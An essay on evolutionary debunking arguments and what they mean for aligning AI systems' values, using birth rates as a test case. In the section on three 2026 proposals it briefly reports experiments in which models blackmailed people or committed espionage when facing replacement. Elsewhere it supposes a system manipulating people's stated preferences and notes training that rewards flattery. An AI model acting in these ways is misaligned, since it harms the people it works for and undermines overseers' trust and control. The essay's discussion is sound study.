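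A better argument for taking selection seriously is that people must be alive to value anything. Whatever a person cares about, she has a reason to want people to survive and go on caring about it.

It is true that there must be somebody left to value things, but this supports less than it seems to. It requires only that a way of life survive, while selection favors whichever one grows fastest. If one keeps its numbers steady while another grows, selection favors the second, even though both survive.

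The argument is stronger if the faster group takes the slower group's land. Then the slower group may have to grow, or at least arm itself, to survive. Even so, growth is only a means for its members, and they could reasonably prefer a treaty. People also value some things above their own survival, such as a father who runs into a burning house to save his son.

Explaining what caused people to hold a value does not justify it. A woman may know that seven times eight is 56 because a teacher shouted it at her, but the shouting does not make it true. Another defense of selection confuses cause with justification in this way. It holds that if no god hands out values and physics contains none, then genetic and cultural selection gave people the values they have, and anyone who denies selection's authority seems to have no other basis for values.

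Another candidate is constructivism, the view that a consideration is a reason for someone if she would still judge it to be one after making her judgments consistent with each other and with the facts. An essay in The New Atlantis defends an evolutionary ethics without absolute objectivity, though its author denies that this means anything goes. On either view, what people care about matters, and selection only partly explains how they came to care about it.

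Dennett adds that people, unlike the parts of an organism, can drop goals and switch allegiances at any time. The cells in a finger almost never leave descendants outside the body, so selection has made them serve it completely. Dennett warns against admiring these cells and compares their selflessness to the obedience of zealots or zombies. A civilization whose members served its growth as cells serve a body would be a poor ideal, even if it lasted.

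### Rejecting a value because selection produced it

It is also a mistake to reject a value merely because selection produced it. Evolutionary debunking arguments use the evolutionary origin of a value or belief to cast doubt on it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, illustrate this with a case adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab does grow there), but you have lost your grounds for holding it. If selection gave people their moral beliefs because those beliefs led to more offspring, perhaps people have lost their grounds for those beliefs too.

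The best-known argument of this kind, in Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), has a narrower target. Street begins with judgments common in all cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and should repay kindness. She then imagines creatures who think a kindness is a reason to harm whoever did it. Such creatures would leave few descendants, which explains why we never meet them. Chimpanzees also seem to feel that one favor calls for another. Street suggests that if people had evolved more as lions did, a mother might hardly resent a male who killed her young.

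Street uses this against realists, by whom she means people who think that some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks, even after reflection. A realist has to say how selection relates to these independent truths. If there is no relation, people are like sailors who set out for Bermuda, let the wind and tides steer, and would need extraordinary luck to arrive. A realist could instead claim that selection led our ancestors toward the truth, as it led cheetahs toward speed. But this is a scientific hypothesis, and a simpler one explains our values without assuming that they are true. People who cared for their children had more surviving children, whether or not such care was objectively right.

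A realist might hope that reflection corrects the distortions selection has introduced into people's values. Street agrees that reflection has changed those values a great deal. But people can only test one value against others, which selection also influenced, so she thinks reflection cannot be relied on to correct the distortions. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, replies that realists can accept the first half of the dilemma if a certain basic claim about value is true, and the second half if it is false. He argues that Darwin therefore gives them no new cause for worry.

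Street concludes that values depend on the attitudes of the people who hold them, not that people should give up their values. If values do depend on those attitudes, the influence of selection no longer counts as contamination.

Cofnas doubts that the evolutionary explanations are as powerful as Street claims. His main example is the taboo on incest between siblings, which many scientists trace to an inborn lack of sexual interest in anyone a person grew up with. That instinct alone doesn't explain why the taboo is specifically about siblings, or why people condemn incest by others. Power and deliberate choice may also have shaped the rule.

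Some philosophers debunk only certain values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer hold that selection explains people's favoritism toward themselves and their families but not the principle that everyone's good counts equally, so that principle survives. Cofnas answers that all these explanations only describe how a belief *could* have evolved, and that he can give one for impartial benevolence too. This makes it suspiciously easy to debunk the values one already dislikes.

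The origin of a value does matter when the value rests on a belief that its history discredits. Suppose a member of the clan supports revenge killing because she thinks the ghosts of the dead demand it. If she learns that the custom lasted because it frightened off land thieves, and that her elders invented the ghosts, she has lost her reason to support the custom. A father's love for his daughter does not depend on any such belief.

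### When an AI system reads the same arguments

Dale and Saad ask what these arguments mean for alignment. An AI system could aim at what people actually prefer, or at what they would prefer if they were better informed and more consistent. It could follow the result of a procedure such as a referendum. Its makers could also give it a moral standard, either directly ("benefit all sentient beings") or indirectly ("do whatever the true moral theory recommends").

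Debunking arguments affect all of these targets. A system that seeks the true moral theory might conclude from Street's argument that human opinions are no evidence about that theory. A system that follows people's preferences would have to consider that some people change their preferences when they learn where those preferences came from. If the target is the result of a vote, the arguments may affect who should get to vote. For example, people might exclude digital minds only because their ancestors never had digital minds to cooperate with.

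Keeping the arguments away from the system would probably fail. A capable system could work them out, or notice the gap in its reading and infer that the missing arguments must be good. Training it to respond to them is also risky. A system that learned to reject prejudice against animals as a product of tribal instincts might also reject loyalty to friends and family, which has similar origins.

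Dale and Saad therefore think that developers should prefer systems that change their values too little, rather than too much, in response to debunking arguments, as long as people can correct them later. A foolish response to such an argument could make a safe system dangerous, and a sensible one would not fix a system that was already dangerous. However, a system that seldom changes its values may keep some prejudices longer than it should.

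Dale and Saad also suggest a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. Suppose each of three members has a 10 percent chance of falling for a bad argument. If their mistakes are independent, all three will fall for it only once in a thousand times. But Dale and Saad's illustration uses three copies of GPT-4 with different fine-tuning, and copies of one model are likely to share weaknesses. If one bad argument in twenty exploits a flaw that all three share, at least that proportion will get through.

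### Low birth rates as a test

The choice of target greatly affects what an AI system would do about low birth rates, Hanson's main example. Suppose a country has 1.4 births per woman and needs 2.1 to replace itself (the numbers are invented), and its government asks the system to advise families and plan policy.

| What the system aims at | Births per woman | Size of each generation compared with the last |
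|---|---|---|
| The fitness of each family's genes | 4 | 1.90 |
| What people choose now | 1.4 | 0.67 |
| What people endorse on reflection | 1.7 | 0.81 |

A system that aimed at genetic fitness would discourage contraception and long schooling. At four births per woman, the population would be over 600 times as large after ten generations, and the system would have no reason to stop before land or food ran out. If it aimed at the fitness of the country's culture instead, it might ignore births and pay for missionaries, since converts also carry the culture. So "fitness" is not a definite target until somebody decides what is under selection, and the couples the system advises want neither result.

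Romania tried the cruder version without AI in 1966, when the government banned most abortions and restricted contraceptives to raise the birth rate. Births per woman rose from 1.9 to 3.7 within a year, then fell again as people found ways around the ban. By common estimates, about 10,000 women had died from unsafe abortions by the time the ban ended in 1989.

A system that aimed at present choices would help people have the small families they are having. The population would fall to about 13 percent of its size in five generations, which would count as a success by the system's standard. But present choices depend on rents, working hours and what people happen to know. A couple who stopped at one child because they could not afford another bedroom may have wanted more.

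To find out what people endorse, the system would have to tell them how fertility declines with age, what their pensions will depend on and why customs about family size have changed, and then listen to what they say. Suppose 100 women have 140 children between them, and on reflection 40 would have wanted one more and 10 one fewer. The total would then be 170, or the 1.7 children per woman in the table. Reflection might therefore raise the birth rate without restoring replacement, because the number of children people endorse need not match the number replacement requires.

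People may also be content with their own families and still be sad that their language is dying out, which no couple can change by having one more child. They are in the position of Alexander's fish farmers, so the system would have to ask what they want to do together as well as what each of them wants. They might vote for higher taxes to support parents, decide to welcome immigrants, or accept a smaller country.

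A system that aims at endorsement could cheat by producing that endorsement itself. For example, it could persuade people to want three children and then report that they want three. So the target has to limit how the system may influence people's answers. At the least, the system should say nothing false and present the opposing case.

### Three proposals from 2026

Heylighen, Sornette and colleagues, and a third team all start from the idea that selection shaped human values, but they give AI developers quite different advice.

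Heylighen is the least worried about language models. Living things value what keeps them going because they would otherwise fall apart, but a language model does not have to maintain itself. Developers and users have selected it for usefulness, so it has no drive to survive or dominate. It has also absorbed human values from human writing, because a plausible continuation of a text is usually a decent one. Heylighen concludes that the real task is to get models to apply these values intelligently.

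Sornette and colleagues also think that models absorb human behavior from human writing, but they point out that this writing is full of threats, unequal treaties and extortion. They cite experiments by Anthropic in which models from several developers resorted to blackmail or corporate espionage in simulated companies when they faced replacement or conflicting goals. Heylighen mentions blackmail as something that guardrails can prevent, but he also writes that models will not produce unethical continuations because these are so improbable. The experiments count against this second claim, and a model can act as a cornered person would without having an evolved will to live.

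Heylighen also argues that no system could pursue one goal relentlessly, because it would have too many possibilities to examine. He estimates that chess alone allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. But chess programs whose only goal is to win beat every human player while examining a tiny fraction of these sequences.

Since humanity has no coherent objective, Sornette and colleagues recommend that governments concentrate on who controls AI and how fast it spreads. They would keep some of the delays in large decisions, such as approval in several steps, because delay has often given people time to live with their disagreements. They also argue that morality is too changeable to serve as a fixed target. Some societies short of food once abandoned their old people, and selection may have favored this because it helped the group survive. During the pandemic, people who had prized privacy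 came to regard refusing to share health data as irresponsible. These examples are weaker than they look. People who want to protect both privacy and lives may strike a different balance when a virus is killing their neighbors, without any change in what they value. And even if abandoning the old helped a group survive, the old may not have agreed to it.

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) write that evolution fitted human values for short-term survival and loyalty to a tribe, not for large societies with powerful technology. They do not want AI to copy the preferences people reveal in their behavior. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80 percent of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, while only about 30 percent of adults think physical punishment is necessary. The first figure includes shouting, so the two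 are not quite comparable. Similarly, 68 percent of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services, though many of them would presumably rather live in a country where this was not true.

They instead propose a floor of minimum requirements that no local preference can override. An AI system should try to solve the user's actual problem, but only by accurate, honest and lawful means, and it should refuse if there are none. Beyond these requirements, it should adapt to people's differing values. Family size would be one of the matters left to those values, because no external test shows that three children are better than one. The system could explain the arguments on each side but not exaggerate the joys of parenthood to raise the birth rate, even if the parents would end up happier.

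As Kazeev and Phan say, the floor does not determine what anyone should want. They compare it to the things that people need whatever their goals are. Its lawfulness requirement fits awkwardly with a law like Romania's. They use "lawfulness" to mean that rules should apply predictably to everyone, and they do not require AI to carry out every lawful request, but a system that may not help people evade the law would have been little use to a Romanian woman who wanted contraceptives. The case for accuracy and honesty is stronger, because people cannot reflect properly on their values if the system that informs them flatters or deceives them.

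Of the three, only Kazeev and Phan offer a test that a developer could apply to a single answer. The measures Sornette and colleagues propose would matter more where many systems compete, because even honest assistants can help their users into a trap.

### What to do about a selection pressure

The survival of a practice is useful evidence when people care about the practice's effect, there is good reason to think that this effect explains the survival, and conditions have not changed much. The Fijian food taboos meet these criteria fairly well, but if the reefs became safe, the taboos' long history would not be evidence about whether a pregnant woman should eat eel.

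A pressure is worth resisting when it threatens something people still value after learning how they came to value it. Training AI systems on users' ratings creates such a pressure, because people tend to reward agreement more than correction even though they say they want honest answers. Kazeev and Phan recommend judging a business plan or a medical recommendation by its results where possible, because flattery does not change the results. However, the power needed to resist a pressure can do more damage than the pressure itself.

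Many results of selection, such as "chided" replacing "chid", require no resistance. People can also accept a value such as love of children without sharing its evolutionary purpose, because they are glad to have it.

The growth of the Amish raises all of these possibilities. It is evidence that close communities and early marriage can keep birth rates high even in a rich country, which other people who want more children could learn from, but not that the Amish are right about electricity or the place of women. A liberal society that feared becoming a minority could make it easier for its own members to have the children they want and make sure that Amish children are free to leave. If it tried to limit Amish families by force, it would give up the freedom it hoped to preserve.
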